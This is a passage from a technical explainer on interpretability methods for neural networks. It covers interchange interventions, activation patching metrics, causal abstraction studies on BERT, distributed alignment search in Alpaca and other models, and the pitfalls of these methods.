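$$\text{LD} = \text{logit(True)} - \text{logit(Unknown)}$$

It is positive when the model prefers True and negative when it prefers Unknown. To compare pairs, Thavarasa and Sukumar express the effect of a swap as a share of the distance between the base run and the source run:

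$$R = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{swap}} - \text{LD}_{\text{base}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{source}} - \text{LD}_{\text{base}}}$$

A value of 0 means the swap had no effect on LD, and 1 means it moved LD all the way to its source value. The recovered probability is the same fraction with an answer's probability in place of LD, though some papers report only the change in probability.

These measures can disagree considerably about a single swap. Suppose that LD is 4 in the base run and −2 in the source run, and that no other token has a noticeable probability:

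| LD after the swap | Probability of True | Share of LD recovered | Share of probability recovered | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0% | 0% | True |
| 1 | 0.73 | 50% | 29% | True |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 65% | 53% | True |
| −0.1 | 0.48 | 68% | 59% | Unknown |
| −2 | 0.12 | 100% | 100% | Unknown |

The model's internal state barely changes between the third and fourth rows, but the answer flips and the pair's contribution to IIA goes from 0 to 1. When several sites each contribute part of the effect, IIA can miss most of them and assign the whole effect to the one that pushes the model over the threshold.

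Probability has a similar weakness. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They recommend logit difference for exploration, because each component adds to the residual stream and logits are a nearly linear function of it. Accuracy is better for the final test of a hypothesis, since the hypothesis is about which answer the model gives.

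Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 before the swap, so no swap could lower it by more than that on average. Swapping the activation of one attention head that favours the wrong name lowered it by 0.022, which was below their detection threshold, but they did detect the head when they measured logit difference.

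But a swap that only damages the model can still score well on logit difference. If a swap destroys all information about the answer and leaves both logits equal, LD is 0, which counts as 67 per cent recovery in the example. Logit difference also excludes every answer outside the chosen two, so on RuleTaker a swap could make the model answer False without affecting the difference between True and Unknown. Thavarasa and Sukumar guard against such cases by counting a change of answer only if "dog" and "cat" together keep at least 30 per cent of the probability.

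Another option is KL divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens differ from those in a reference run. It reflects any change in these probabilities, including changes unrelated to the logical problem. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures, since the extra calculation takes little compute compared with running the model.

### Related experiments

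The literature uses overlapping names for these experiments. Heimersheim and Nanda treat "activation patching" and "interchange intervention" as names for the same technique, while Mueller and colleagues use "activation patching" for any experiment that overwrites activations, including with zeros or noise. What differs is which run the researcher alters, what goes in, and what counts as a result:

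| Method | Run the researcher alters | What replaces the activation | What the researcher looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention | Base | Activation from the source run | The answer the procedure predicts |
| Denoising | Corrupted input | Activation from the clean run | Return of the clean answer |
| Noising | Clean input | Activation from the corrupted run | Loss of the clean answer |
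| Zero ablation | Clean input | Zeros | Loss of the clean answer |
| Mean ablation | Clean input | Average over many inputs | Loss of the clean answer |
| Path patching | Clean or corrupted input | Activation from the other run, passed to only one later component | A change through that route |

The clean input here is the one whose answer the researcher wants to explain, and the corrupted input is an altered version with a different answer.

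A swap lets the researcher choose what to change, which ablation does not. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". A source prompt about the Louvre helps find where the model handles the landmark, while an Italian version of the sentence helps find where it stores the language.

Some researchers corrupt an input by adding random noise to the vectors of its key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with replacing the words when testing how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Restoring groups of neighbouring MLPs had a clear peak effect around layer 16 when they used noise, but a much weaker peak when they replaced words. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. They recommend replacing words where possible, because noise may disrupt the model in ways that ordinary text does not.

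### Sufficient and necessary

Denoising tests whether a site is *sufficient* to restore an answer, and noising tests whether the site is *necessary* to maintain the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show why the results can differ. In each circuit, components $A$ and $B$ feed into $C$, which determines the answer. $A$ and $B$ are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

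| Circuit | Clean run | Corrupted run | Corrupted run with $A$ restored | Clean run with $A$ corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C = A \text{ AND } B$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $C = A \text{ OR } B$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the AND circuit, $A$ is necessary but not sufficient, so only noising finds it. In the OR circuit, $A$ is sufficient but not necessary, so only denoising finds it. The same holds for $B$.

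A model that applies a rule needs an AND, because it has to combine the fact with the rule. An OR arises if the text also states that Harry is round. Corrupting either the stated conclusion or the rule then leaves the answer at True, so a researcher who corrupts only one at a time might conclude that the model uses neither. Corrupting both would show that it uses at least one. A model can also contain an OR internally, when a second component takes over from one that the researcher has disabled.

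Both terms depend on what else differs between the runs. If the corrupted input changes only the rule, the fact is intact, and restoring the rule alone restores the answer even in the AND circuit. A late site can also be sufficient for a trivial reason. Restoring the activation at the question mark after the last layer always restores the answer, because that activation already contains everything the model has computed for that answer.

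In Chauhan and colleagues' zeroing tests at layer 4 of GPT-2 small, keeping only the question mark's activation and zeroing the rest was enough for high accuracy. Accuracy was low when they zeroed only the full stops, even though the question mark kept its activation. They suspected that the other tokens diluted the information at the question mark, and accuracy did fall gradually as they restored more of those tokens' activations.

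*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises papers that call a set of components *the* mechanism because replacing them changes a behaviour. The experiment shows that intervening on those components is enough to shift the model's output on average, but intervening on others might do the same. The paper recommends testing in both directions, as Heimersheim and Nanda do, but calls this only one step towards showing necessity. Claiming that a particular answer would have been different without a component also requires a causal model that specifies what stays fixed.

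For a whole circuit, one test is to replace the activations of every component outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller and colleagues define the circuit's *faithfulness* as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's logit difference, and 0 means that it does no better than the ablated model. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend varied inputs for such a test, which change every variable in the proposed circuit, because narrow ones can leave a missing component unnoticed.

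None of these tests shows the route by which a site affects the answer. Suppose swapping the rule's condition at position 5 changes the answer from True to Unknown. An attention head at the question mark may read position 5 directly, or the condition may first affect position 8, where the model infers that Harry is round, and reach the question mark from there.

Path patching can separate these cases. The researcher gives the source activation only to the head at the question mark and lets every other component receive the original. If the answer changes, the direct route is enough to change it. To test the other route, the researcher swaps position 5, records the resulting activation at position 8, and inserts only that activation into a fresh base run. Geiger and colleagues describe such experiments as recursive interchange interventions, because the inserted activation comes from a run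 that already contains a swap.

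## First tests: negation and quantifiers in BERT

The interchange intervention began as a way to test how BERT handles the word "not". In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) wrote a short procedure for reasoning with negation and swapped activations to see whether BERT follows it. They noted that their method had no formal basis yet. A year later, Geiger and colleagues used causal abstraction to give the method a formal basis, and applied it to sentences with several quantifiers, such as "every" and "no".

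Both studies use *natural-language inference*, a task in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis (if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be too), contradicts it, or leaves it open ("neutral").

### How negation reverses an inference

Pugs are dogs, so "Ann has a pug" entails "Ann has a dog", but not the other way round. Adding "not" reverses the direction, so "Ann does not have a dog" entails "Ann does not have a pug".

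The 2020 study tested this with a new dataset, MoNLI. It contains 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one noun, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but the reverse pair is neutral. The noun falls under "not" in 1,202 of the pairs.

After training on SNLI, a general inference dataset, BERT got 94.4 per cent of the pairs without negation right but only 2.2 per cent of the pairs with it. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so BERT was almost always answering as if "not" weren't there. Only 38 examples in SNLI have a negation in both sentences, so BERT had little chance to learn how negation changes the answer. After further training on some of the negated pairs, it got 90.0 per cent right on others with different nouns.

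That looks like a general rule about "not", but Geiger and colleagues considered it weak evidence, since a model can pass such a test without having any particular internal structure. They proposed a procedure, INFER, that BERT might be using. INFER has one intermediate variable, *lexrel*, which holds the relation between the two nouns. If the sentences contain "not", the procedure reverses the relation before answering:

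| Noun in premise, noun in hypothesis | *lexrel* | Answer without "not" | Answer with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| pugs, dogs | Specific to general | Entailment | Neutral |
| trees, elms | General to specific | Neutral | Entailment |

Suppose the base is a negated pair that goes from "trees" to "elms", so the answer is entailment, and the source goes from "pugs" to "dogs". If a site holds *lexrel*, copying its value from the source into the base should make BERT process the base as if it went from specific to general. Because the base still contains "not", the answer should change to neutral.

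This test is stronger when the source doesn't contain "not". The answer for both the source and the base is then entailment, so if the site held the answer instead of the relation, the intervention would leave the base's answer unchanged.

### Seven million swaps at one site

The researchers considered 36 sites, covering BERT's 12 layers at each of three positions: the noun in the premise, the noun in the hypothesis, and a special marker at the start of the input whose final activation determines the answer. Swapping between all pairs of examples at every site would have taken almost 300 million runs, so they tried a random sample of swaps at each site. They then ran every pair, about 7 million swaps, at the most promising site, which was layer 3 at the noun in the hypothesis.

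INFER did not predict all the results, so the researchers looked for groups of examples within which it predicted every result. They treated the examples as points in a graph and connected two of them if swaps in both directions gave the answer INFER predicted. A set of points that are all connected to each other is a *clique*. Within a clique, every swap satisfies the matching condition of causal abstraction.

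To rule out sites with no influence, they also required at least one swap in the clique to change the answer. For INFER, one such swap means that both relations occur in the clique, so every swap between examples with different relations must change the answer.

Finding the largest clique in a big graph is impractical, so they used a greedy search. It first dropped examples with too few answer-changing connections, then kept dropping the example with the fewest connections until only a clique remained. This gave four separate cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If each swap had randomized BERT's answer, the expected number of cliques with more than 20 examples would have been less than one hundred-millionth.

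So the result is very unlikely to be noise, but it covers little of the dataset. The four cliques together contain 245 examples, or 9 per cent of MoNLI. The largest includes only 13 of the 69 hyponyms, the nouns by which the study groups its word pairs. "Partially embed" in the title means that, for some families of words, the activation at this site plays exactly the role of *lexrel*. The swaps don't show that BERT follows INFER on the rest of MoNLI, even though it answers most of those examples correctly.

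They don't show that it fails to, either. The researchers tested only one site fully, and BERT may keep the relation in different places for different inputs. The greedy search may have missed larger cliques. Whole activations may also be too coarse a unit.

Later work supported that last suspicion but complicated the original finding. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) found a perfect match to a similar procedure by swapping learned combinations of neurons. However, the representation that seemed to encode the relation between two words turned out to encode the words themselves. Swapping whole activations can't distinguish these possibilities on MoNLI, because the two nouns determine how they are related.

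### A tree of relations for quantified sentences

INFER has only one step between input and answer. The 2021 study used a procedure with many steps and a dataset, MQNLI, that Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) had built for the purpose in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. Its sentences have a subject, a verb and an object, plus optional adjectives, an adverb and a negation. For example, the premise "Not every sad baker fairly admits not every odd idea" entails "Some baker does not admit no idea", because the premise means that some sad baker fairly admits every odd idea.

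Nouns, verbs and modifiers are easy in this dataset. Two words in the same position are either identical or unrelated, so the task doesn't require word knowledge, such as that pugs are dogs. The hard part is combining quantifiers, negation and modifiers.

The procedure for solving these problems comes from *natural logic*, which works directly on phrases instead of translating them into formulas. The procedure lines up the two sentences and finds the relation between each pair of matching words. It then combines these relations step by step up a tree, first into relations between phrases and finally into the relation between the sentences. The seven possible relations include equivalence, entailment, reverse entailment and independence.

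At each step, the quantifiers determine what happens to the relation below them. "Animal" is more general than "dog", so the relation from "animal" to "dog" is reverse entailment. With "every animal" in the premise and "some dog" in the hypothesis, it becomes entailment, because if every animal sleeps, some dog sleeps (assuming there are dogs). With "some animal" and "every dog", it stays reverse entailment.

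Geiger and colleagues trained BERT and a BiLSTM, an older type of network that processes text token by token in both directions, on the hardest version of the task. Its training set contains just enough information for a simple symbolic learner to work out every step of the tree. Both models got over 99 per cent of the training examples right. On the test set, BERT scored 88.5 per cent and the BiLSTM 46.3 per cent. Guessing among the three labels would give about 33 per cent.

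Besides whole sentences, the training data included pairs of phrases, such as "stale bread" and "bread", labelled with the relation between them. Without these pairs, BERT's test score fell to 54.5 per cent. Because BERT had been trained to compute the intermediate relations on separate phrases, it is less surprising that it might compute them at all. It was still unclear whether BERT used them inside whole sentences.

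### The largest consistent subset

The researchers tested the tree one intermediate relation at a time. For each relation, they wrote a simplified procedure that computes it first, then combines it with the rest of the sentence in a single step. In their illustration, the base pairs "some happy baker" with "no baker", which gives a contradiction. In the source, the premise has a more general noun phrase than the hypothesis. If the source's relation replaces the base's, the base should behave like "some baker" paired with "no happy baker", so the answer should change to neutral.

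They sampled 1,000 examples, which gives a million ordered pairs of base and source for each site, and used only examples the model answered correctly. The score was again the size of the largest clique with at least one swap that should change the answer. They preferred this score, which is grounded in the theory, to the overall share of successful swaps, which is not.

| Relation tested | Largest clique in BERT | Largest clique in the BiLSTM |
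|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrases | 383 | 7 |
| Negation | 214 | 7 |
| Object adjectives | 141 | 9 |
| Subject quantifiers | 131 | 7 |
| Verb phrases | 114 | 4 |
| Subject noun phrases | 67 | 10 |
| Subject nouns | 55 | 12 |

The best match by far was the relation between the object noun phrases, found in layer 4 at the adjective of the premise's object. Unlike BERT, a left-to-right model could not represent this relation there, because the hypothesis comes later in the input.

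Requiring one answer-changing swap is a weaker condition here than for INFER, because changing one of these relations can leave the label unchanged. A clique could therefore consist largely of swaps that were not expected to change the label. The BiLSTM is a useful control for this possibility. If such swaps were enough to produce large cliques, the BiLSTM should have had them too, but its largest clique for any relation had 25 examples.

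Even so, BERT matches the procedure on 383 of the 1,000 examples, and the researchers picked these out after seeing the results. One can't tell from the clique's size whether a new pair of sentences would belong to it. Each relation also has its own clique, so the results don't show that BERT goes through the whole tree on any one set of examples. The small clique for subject noun phrases is a reason to doubt that it does, at least at the sites they tested.

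Geiger and colleagues also compared the best procedure with 22 alternatives, in which the intermediate variable depends on one extra word or leaves out one or two. None had a larger clique. Leaving out both object adjectives reduced the clique to 88 examples, but adding the premise's subject noun reduced it only to 372. The swaps are therefore good evidence that the adjectives matter at this site, but much weaker evidence about whether the subject noun does.

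*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) proposes fixing the partial match by training BERT to represent these phrase relations fully, on the hypothesis that the model would then solve the task perfectly.

### Why probes succeed at more sites than swaps

Both studies also trained probes. On MoNLI, probes for *lexrel* did well at 34 of the 36 sites, and probes for the final answer did well at 32. The only sites where probes did well for the relation but not the answer were layers 3 and 4 at the opening marker. This suggested that BERT might store the relation there before using it. The sample of swaps, however, suggested that BERT stored it at the noun in the hypothesis.

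The 2021 study compared probes with swaps more directly. For the object noun phrases, probes could detect the relation at nearly every site the researchers tested, but swaps reliably changed the answer as predicted at only a few. Such a gap can have several causes.

Probes detect information whether or not the model uses it. If an activation contains the identities of two words, a probe can also learn which relation goes with each combination, even if BERT never computes the relation at that site.

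Researchers check for this with a control task, in which they give the same inputs random labels. A probe that does well on random labels is probably memorizing, so they subtract its score on the control task from its score on the real one. The difference is the probe's *selectivity*. For the object noun phrases, using selectivity didn't change the overall pattern of results. For quantifiers, selectivity was close to zero, because there are so few of them that a probe can memorize every combination.

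A third cause of the gap is a limitation of the swaps. A site where the swap fails may still contribute, because BERT may also use a second copy of the relation.

The researchers tested only some of the possible sites and reported the best. For the object noun phrases, they swapped activations at the adjectives and nouns of the two phrases and at BERT's special markers, so they would have missed any copy of the relation that BERT kept at the verb. Reporting the best of dozens of sites also favours high scores, though the BiLSTM had the same advantage and still scored very low.

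## Finding a variable that is spread across many neurons

Each swap in the BERT studies replaced a whole activation of 768 numbers, or *neurons*, and so carried over everything the activation held. Swapping fewer neurons doesn't separate variables that share the same neurons, as the sum and difference do in the earlier two-number activation. In 2023 Geiger and colleagues proposed *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which uses training to search for the combinations of neurons that hold a variable.

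### Too much or too little

Their example is a network with two inputs, $p$ and $q$, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

The network answers True if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8.

| $p, q$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | False |
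| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

The answers equal $p$ AND $q$, but $h_1$ alone does not hold $p$. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping $p$ should give 1 AND 1, which is True. But copying $h_1$ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays False.

Copying both neurons gives the wrong answer on other pairs. With (1, 0) as the source, swapping $p$ should again give True, but copying both neurons reproduces the source's answer, False.

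The network still represents $p$ and $q$ separately. Its weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so rotating the hidden values back gives two new coordinates that equal $p$ and $q$. Swapping the coordinate for $p$ gives the predicted answer on every pair. The neuron swap failed only because it used the wrong coordinates.

### Swapping along a direction

Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the activations at a site in the base and source runs. To swap only part of the activation, choose some perpendicular directions of length 1 and write them as the rows of a matrix $R$. The swap replaces $h_b$ with

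$$h_b + R^\top R\,(h_s - h_b)$$

Multiplying by $R$ measures how much the source differs from the base along each direction, and multiplying by $R^\top$ then turns those measurements back into a change to the activation.

Suppose $h_b = (1, 3)$, $h_s = (5, 2)$, and the variable lies along the single direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Then:

1. The source minus the base is (4, −1).
2. Along the direction, this difference measures $(4 - 1)/\sqrt{2} = 3/\sqrt{2}$.
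3. As a change to the activation, that is $3/\sqrt{2} \times (1, 1)/\sqrt{2} = (1.5, 1.5)$.
4. The new activation is (1, 3) + (1.5, 1.5) = (2.5, 4.5).

After the swap, the new numbers add up to 7, as in the source, and the second still exceeds the first by 2, as in the base.

Older kinds of swap are special cases of this formula. If $R$ contains as many directions as the activation has neurons, the formula replaces the whole activation. If each direction points along one neuron, the formula swaps those neurons. A procedure with several variables needs a separate set of directions for each variable, with all the directions perpendicular to one another. Each set can take its values from a different source.

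Activity outside the directions keeps its base value. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this activity as having no function in the behaviour, which is true only if the procedure's variables account for everything at the site that affects the answer.

### Learning the directions

In a real model nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS learns it. The researcher chooses a procedure, a site and a number of directions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this a "what-then-where" strategy, because the procedure comes first and the search for its location second. Training then adjusts $R$ by gradient descent to minimize

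$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log P_R(\hat{y}_{b,s})$$

Here $\hat{y}_{b,s}$ is the procedure's answer for the base $b$ when the variable takes its value from the source $s$, and $P_R$ is the probability that the network gives this answer after the swap. This is the usual cross-entropy loss. The network's weights and the procedure stay fixed.

Because the procedure supplies the target answers, a high score on the training pairs could come from fitting those pairs. A fair test needs pairs held out of training. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on a small trained network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. They used 640,000 examples for training and set aside 19,200, but the scores they published for this task are on the training data, from the best of three runs. A rotation of the network's 16 neurons has only 120 free parameters,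 so memorization is unlikely to explain much of those scores. For BERT, the rotation has almost 300,000 free parameters and training used between 10,000 and 24,000 examples, so testing on held-out examples matters much more.

These are the best scores on the equality task, where guessing gives about 50 per cent:

| What the procedure's variables hold | DAS | Best block of neighbouring neurons | Neurons closest to the learned directions |
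|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 100% | 60% | 73% |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 99% | 64% | 60% |
| Which object comes first | 55% | 54% | 48% |

The last row matters because its procedure also solves the task, storing only the first object and doing everything else in one final step. DAS could not align the network with it.

The researchers trained a second rotation inside the directions for the first pair's equality to test whether those directions hold the identities of the objects. It scored 51 per cent, so the network appears to store the relation itself. The same kind of test on BERT's word relation scored 97 to 98 per cent, which showed that the supposed relation consisted of the two words.

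In BERT, DAS matched the negation procedure perfectly in layer 9 at the opening marker, using 256 directions for the word relation and 256 for negation. The neurons closest to the learned directions scored no better than 51 per cent. The comparison with blocks of neurons is less reliable, because the paper reports the same nine scores for BERT and the equality network, to two decimal places. One set is probably a copying error.

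Geiger and colleagues also tried DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which solve the equality task no better than chance. The score stayed at chance in small networks but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large random layer contains many directions and a few of them happen to push the answer the right way. The result on small networks reassured them, but it may not carry over to language models, which have large activations.

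### Two price limits in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. One prompt, for example, told Alpaca to say yes only if an item "costs between 1.30 and 8.55 dollars" and no otherwise, then gave an amount such as 3.50 dollars. All prices were below 10 dollars. The two limits were between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars apart, because Alpaca made too many errors when the gap was smaller or larger. With these restrictions, it answered 85 per cent of the prompts correctly.

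An activation in Alpaca has 4,096 neurons, so trying every possible number of directions would take thousands of training runs. The researchers' extension, *Boundless DAS*, also learns the number. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source value to copy. Training gradually moves the weights towards 0 or 1, and the researchers round them for the final test. Where the search succeeded, each variable needed only 5 to 10 per cent of the coordinates.

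They compared four procedures, all of which solve the task:

| Procedure | Variable to swap | Highest IIA | Approximate IIA with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 90% | 50% |
| Both limits | That, and whether the amount is below the upper limit | 86% | 50% |
| Midpoint | The midpoint between the limits | 70% | 60% |
| Bracket | The two limits as one unit | 72% | 60% |

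The comparison-based procedures match Alpaca about as well as its accuracy allows. They are compatible, since the lower-limit procedure leaves the other comparison to its final step. The two Boolean variables joined by AND resemble a rule with two conditions, so this is one of the closer analogues of the Harry problem in a general-purpose model.

The evidence against the midpoint and the bracket is weaker than it looks from the scores. Wu and colleagues searched the tokens from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt, plus one token before that digit as a control. Alpaca reads the limits earlier in the prompt. If it stored the bracket at the tokens of the limits, and its attention heads read it from there to compare it with the amount, the search would have missed it. The researchers warn that a failed search doesn't prove a variable is absent.

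Wu and colleagues tested every fifth layer from 0 to 30. Scores were high around layer 10 at token 75, shortly after the amount, and in late layers at the final token. Scores dropped between these two positions, at tokens 76 to 79. From this pattern, they concluded that Alpaca finishes the comparisons around layer 10 and later copies the results to the token where it answers.

#### Do the directions work on other prompts?

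A rotation in Alpaca has 16.8 million entries, so overfitting is a serious risk. To test for it, the researchers kept the learned directions fixed and changed the prompts. Directions learned with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars scored 94 per cent with those limits and 95 per cent with limits of 2.51 and 5.51 dollars. When the prompts began with irrelevant introductions (twenty in all, written by GPT-4), the score was 83 per cent and Alpaca's accuracy was 84 per cent. The score was also 83 per cent when the prompt asked for "True" or "False" instead of yes or no. The scores fell mainly in the last layers at the final token, where the activation probably holds the answer word.

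On problems that Alpaca gets wrong, the highest score was 71 per cent. Wu and colleagues compare this with Alpaca's accuracy of 0 on the same problems and suggest that the model uses the same mechanism there. But a swap that had no effect would score above 0. Its score would be the share of pairs on which the swap should change the correct answer, because on those pairs Alpaca's wrong answer already matches the new correct one.

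The most convincing control used a LLaMA model of the same size with random weights, which can't do the task. Boundless DAS reached up to 69 per cent on it, against 66 per cent for always giving the most frequent answer. It also found directions that made the random model output "dog" and "give" in place of yes and no. The random model's score fell to 0 on the changed prompts, and also when the researchers applied the directions to a second random model. The directions in Alpaca still worked on the changed prompts, so chance structure is a poor explanation for them.

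### DAS against other methods

DAS has an advantage over methods that construct their directions without using the procedure. Mueller and colleagues measured this advantage in the causal-variable part of their benchmark. They compared DAS with swapping the whole activation and with three methods that learn which parts of an activation to swap. The first method swaps single neurons, the second swaps *principal components* (the directions in which activations vary most), and the third swaps features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that re-describes an activation using many features, few of them active at once.

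One task uses multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" The procedure first finds the position of the right choice, then looks up its letter. Suppose the right choice is third among A, B, C and D in the base, and second among W, X, Y and Z in the source. Swapping the source's position into the base should give B, while swapping in its letter should give X.

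In another task, models add two-digit numbers, and the variable is whether a 1 carries over to the tens. The carry is 1 for the base 17 + 25 and 0 for the source 30 + 47, so the swap should change the answer from 42 to 32. In a third task, models answer questions about cities, and the swap should, for example, change a city's continent without changing its country or language.

These scores are IIA in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

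| Parts to swap | Position, Gemma-2 2B | Position, Llama-3.1 8B | Carry, Gemma-2 2B | Carry, Llama-3.1 8B | Continent, Gemma-2 2B | Continent, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) | 75 (85) | 75 (83) |
| Neurons | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) | 66 (71) | 68 (80) |
| Principal components | 52 (81) | 53 (74) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) | 63 (70) | 62 (74) |
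| Autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 64 (72) |
| Whole activation | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) | 48 (62) | 53 (62) |

DAS scores highest in nearly every case except Gemma's carry variable, where every method performs at chance. Autoencoder features, which many researchers hoped would be the natural units of a model, do no better than neurons. Sometimes choosing a good layer is enough. In the best layer of Qwen-2.5 0.5B, swapping the whole activation scored 99 per cent for the position variable, compared with 100 per cent for DAS.

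Gemma and Llama may differ in their carry results because Gemma splits a number into single digits, while Llama treats it as one token. The models may also add without using a carry, or they may store the carry in a form that no set of directions captures.

#### Reducing the cost of the search

DAS needs a separate training run for every site and number of directions. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) proposes a way to choose the site with less computation. The method swaps each variable in the procedure and records how the procedure's answer changes, then swaps each candidate site in the network and records how the network's output probabilities change. Optimal transport, a method for matching two collections with the least total mismatch, pairs the variables with sites that have similar effects. The search can start with whole layers and continue inside the best one. A second set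 of input pairs determines how many parts to swap and how strongly, and a third provides the final score.

On the same multiple-choice task, with Gemma-2 2B, they obtained these average scores over five runs:

| Method | Position | Letter | Average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS in every layer | 92.2% | 87.0% | 89.6% | 510 |
| PLOT to choose the layer, then DAS | 88.1% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 25 |
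| PLOT alone, with principal components | 76.4% | 95.8% | 86.1% | 68 |
| Learned selection of principal components | 77.0% | 94.4% | 85.7% | 15 |

PLOT is most useful as a guide for DAS, where it cuts the time by a factor of 20 but lowers accuracy by about two percentage points. Used alone, it is barely more accurate than the older selection method and takes over four times as long. In a run for which Chang and colleagues list the sites, most methods found the position in layer 17 and the letter in layers 20 to 24, which is consistent with a procedure that works out the position before the letter.

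On the equality task, PLOT scored 99.3 per cent by swapping single neurons without any rotation, close to the 99.7 per cent of DAS. Geiger and colleagues had reached only 60 per cent by swapping blocks of neighbouring neurons. The networks differ, and PLOT may combine neurons from several layers and scale the changes, so its interventions aren't always plain swaps. Still, some of the earlier gap may have come from a crude search among neurons.

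### Success through a dormant pathway

Intervening on a learned direction can produce the predicted answers even if the model doesn't normally use the site. Suppose an activation has two neurons. In a version of the Harry problem, the first neuron is 0 when the rule is about tall people and 2 when it is about short people, but no later layer uses it. The second neuron is 0 on every ordinary input, but later layers would add any nonzero value to the score for Unknown. The base activation, with "tall", is (0, 0), and the source activation, with "short", is (2, 0).

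| What the researcher swaps | New activation | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (2, 0) | None |
| Second neuron | (0, 0) | None |
| Both neurons | (2, 0) | None |
| The direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (1, 1) | Pushes it towards Unknown |

The last swap produces the predicted change because it uses variation in the first neuron to activate the second. No input gives (1, 1), and the model must compute the real answer elsewhere. DAS training can easily find such a direction, since the loss depends only on the answers.

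Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised this problem in 2023. Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite it as a risk of "interpretability illusions" in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). They also note that others, including Wu and co-authors in a 2024 reply, have disputed some of these criticisms.

This diagnosis calls for caution because a correct direction can also combine something that later layers use with something they ignore. Suppose two neurons hold $x$ and $y$, and the output is $x + y$. With a base of (1, 2) and a source of (4, 6), swapping $x$ should give 4 + 2 = 6. Swapping along the first neuron gives this result, even though its direction is an equal mixture of (1, 1), which affects the sum, and (1, −1), which doesn't. Neither component isolates $x$ on its own, since swapping along (1, 1) also moves $y$ and gives 10, while swapping along (1, −1) leaves the sum at 3.

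On ordinary inputs, the part of the adding network that affects the output varies with $x$, whereas the part that affects the answer in the Harry example never varies. To check for the second case, a researcher can swap the whole activation between inputs that differ only in the tested variable. If this leaves the answer unchanged but swapping along the learned direction changes it, the second swap has probably activated a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

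### When the alignment can be any function

DAS assumes that a variable lies along directions in activation space, a view known as the *linear representation hypothesis*. Causal abstraction does not specify which coordinates to use, so a researcher could replace the rotation in DAS with a more flexible reversible function.

Sutter and colleagues prove that with no limit on this function, any procedure for a task can be matched to any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

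1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that produces it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to pair with the procedure's variables.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

They consider these assumptions mild. For example, they show that the second almost surely holds for a language model with random weights, if one ignores the computer's rounding of numbers.

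The Harry problem shows roughly why the result is possible. Since every input has its own activation, a sufficiently complicated function can recover the input from the activation. The function can then compute the rule's condition and store it in one coordinate, with the input's identity in the others. After a swap, the coordinates contain the source's condition and the base's identity. The procedure determines the right answer for this combination, and by the third assumption some activation produces that answer. The function that converts the coordinates back only has to return that activation.

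Every swap now gives the predicted answer, but the alignment function computes it. The network supplies little more than a distinct activation for each input and a way to output each answer. The network's own accuracy matters when the swap changes nothing, as when base and source are the same input, because the function must then return the original activation.

#### From proof to practice

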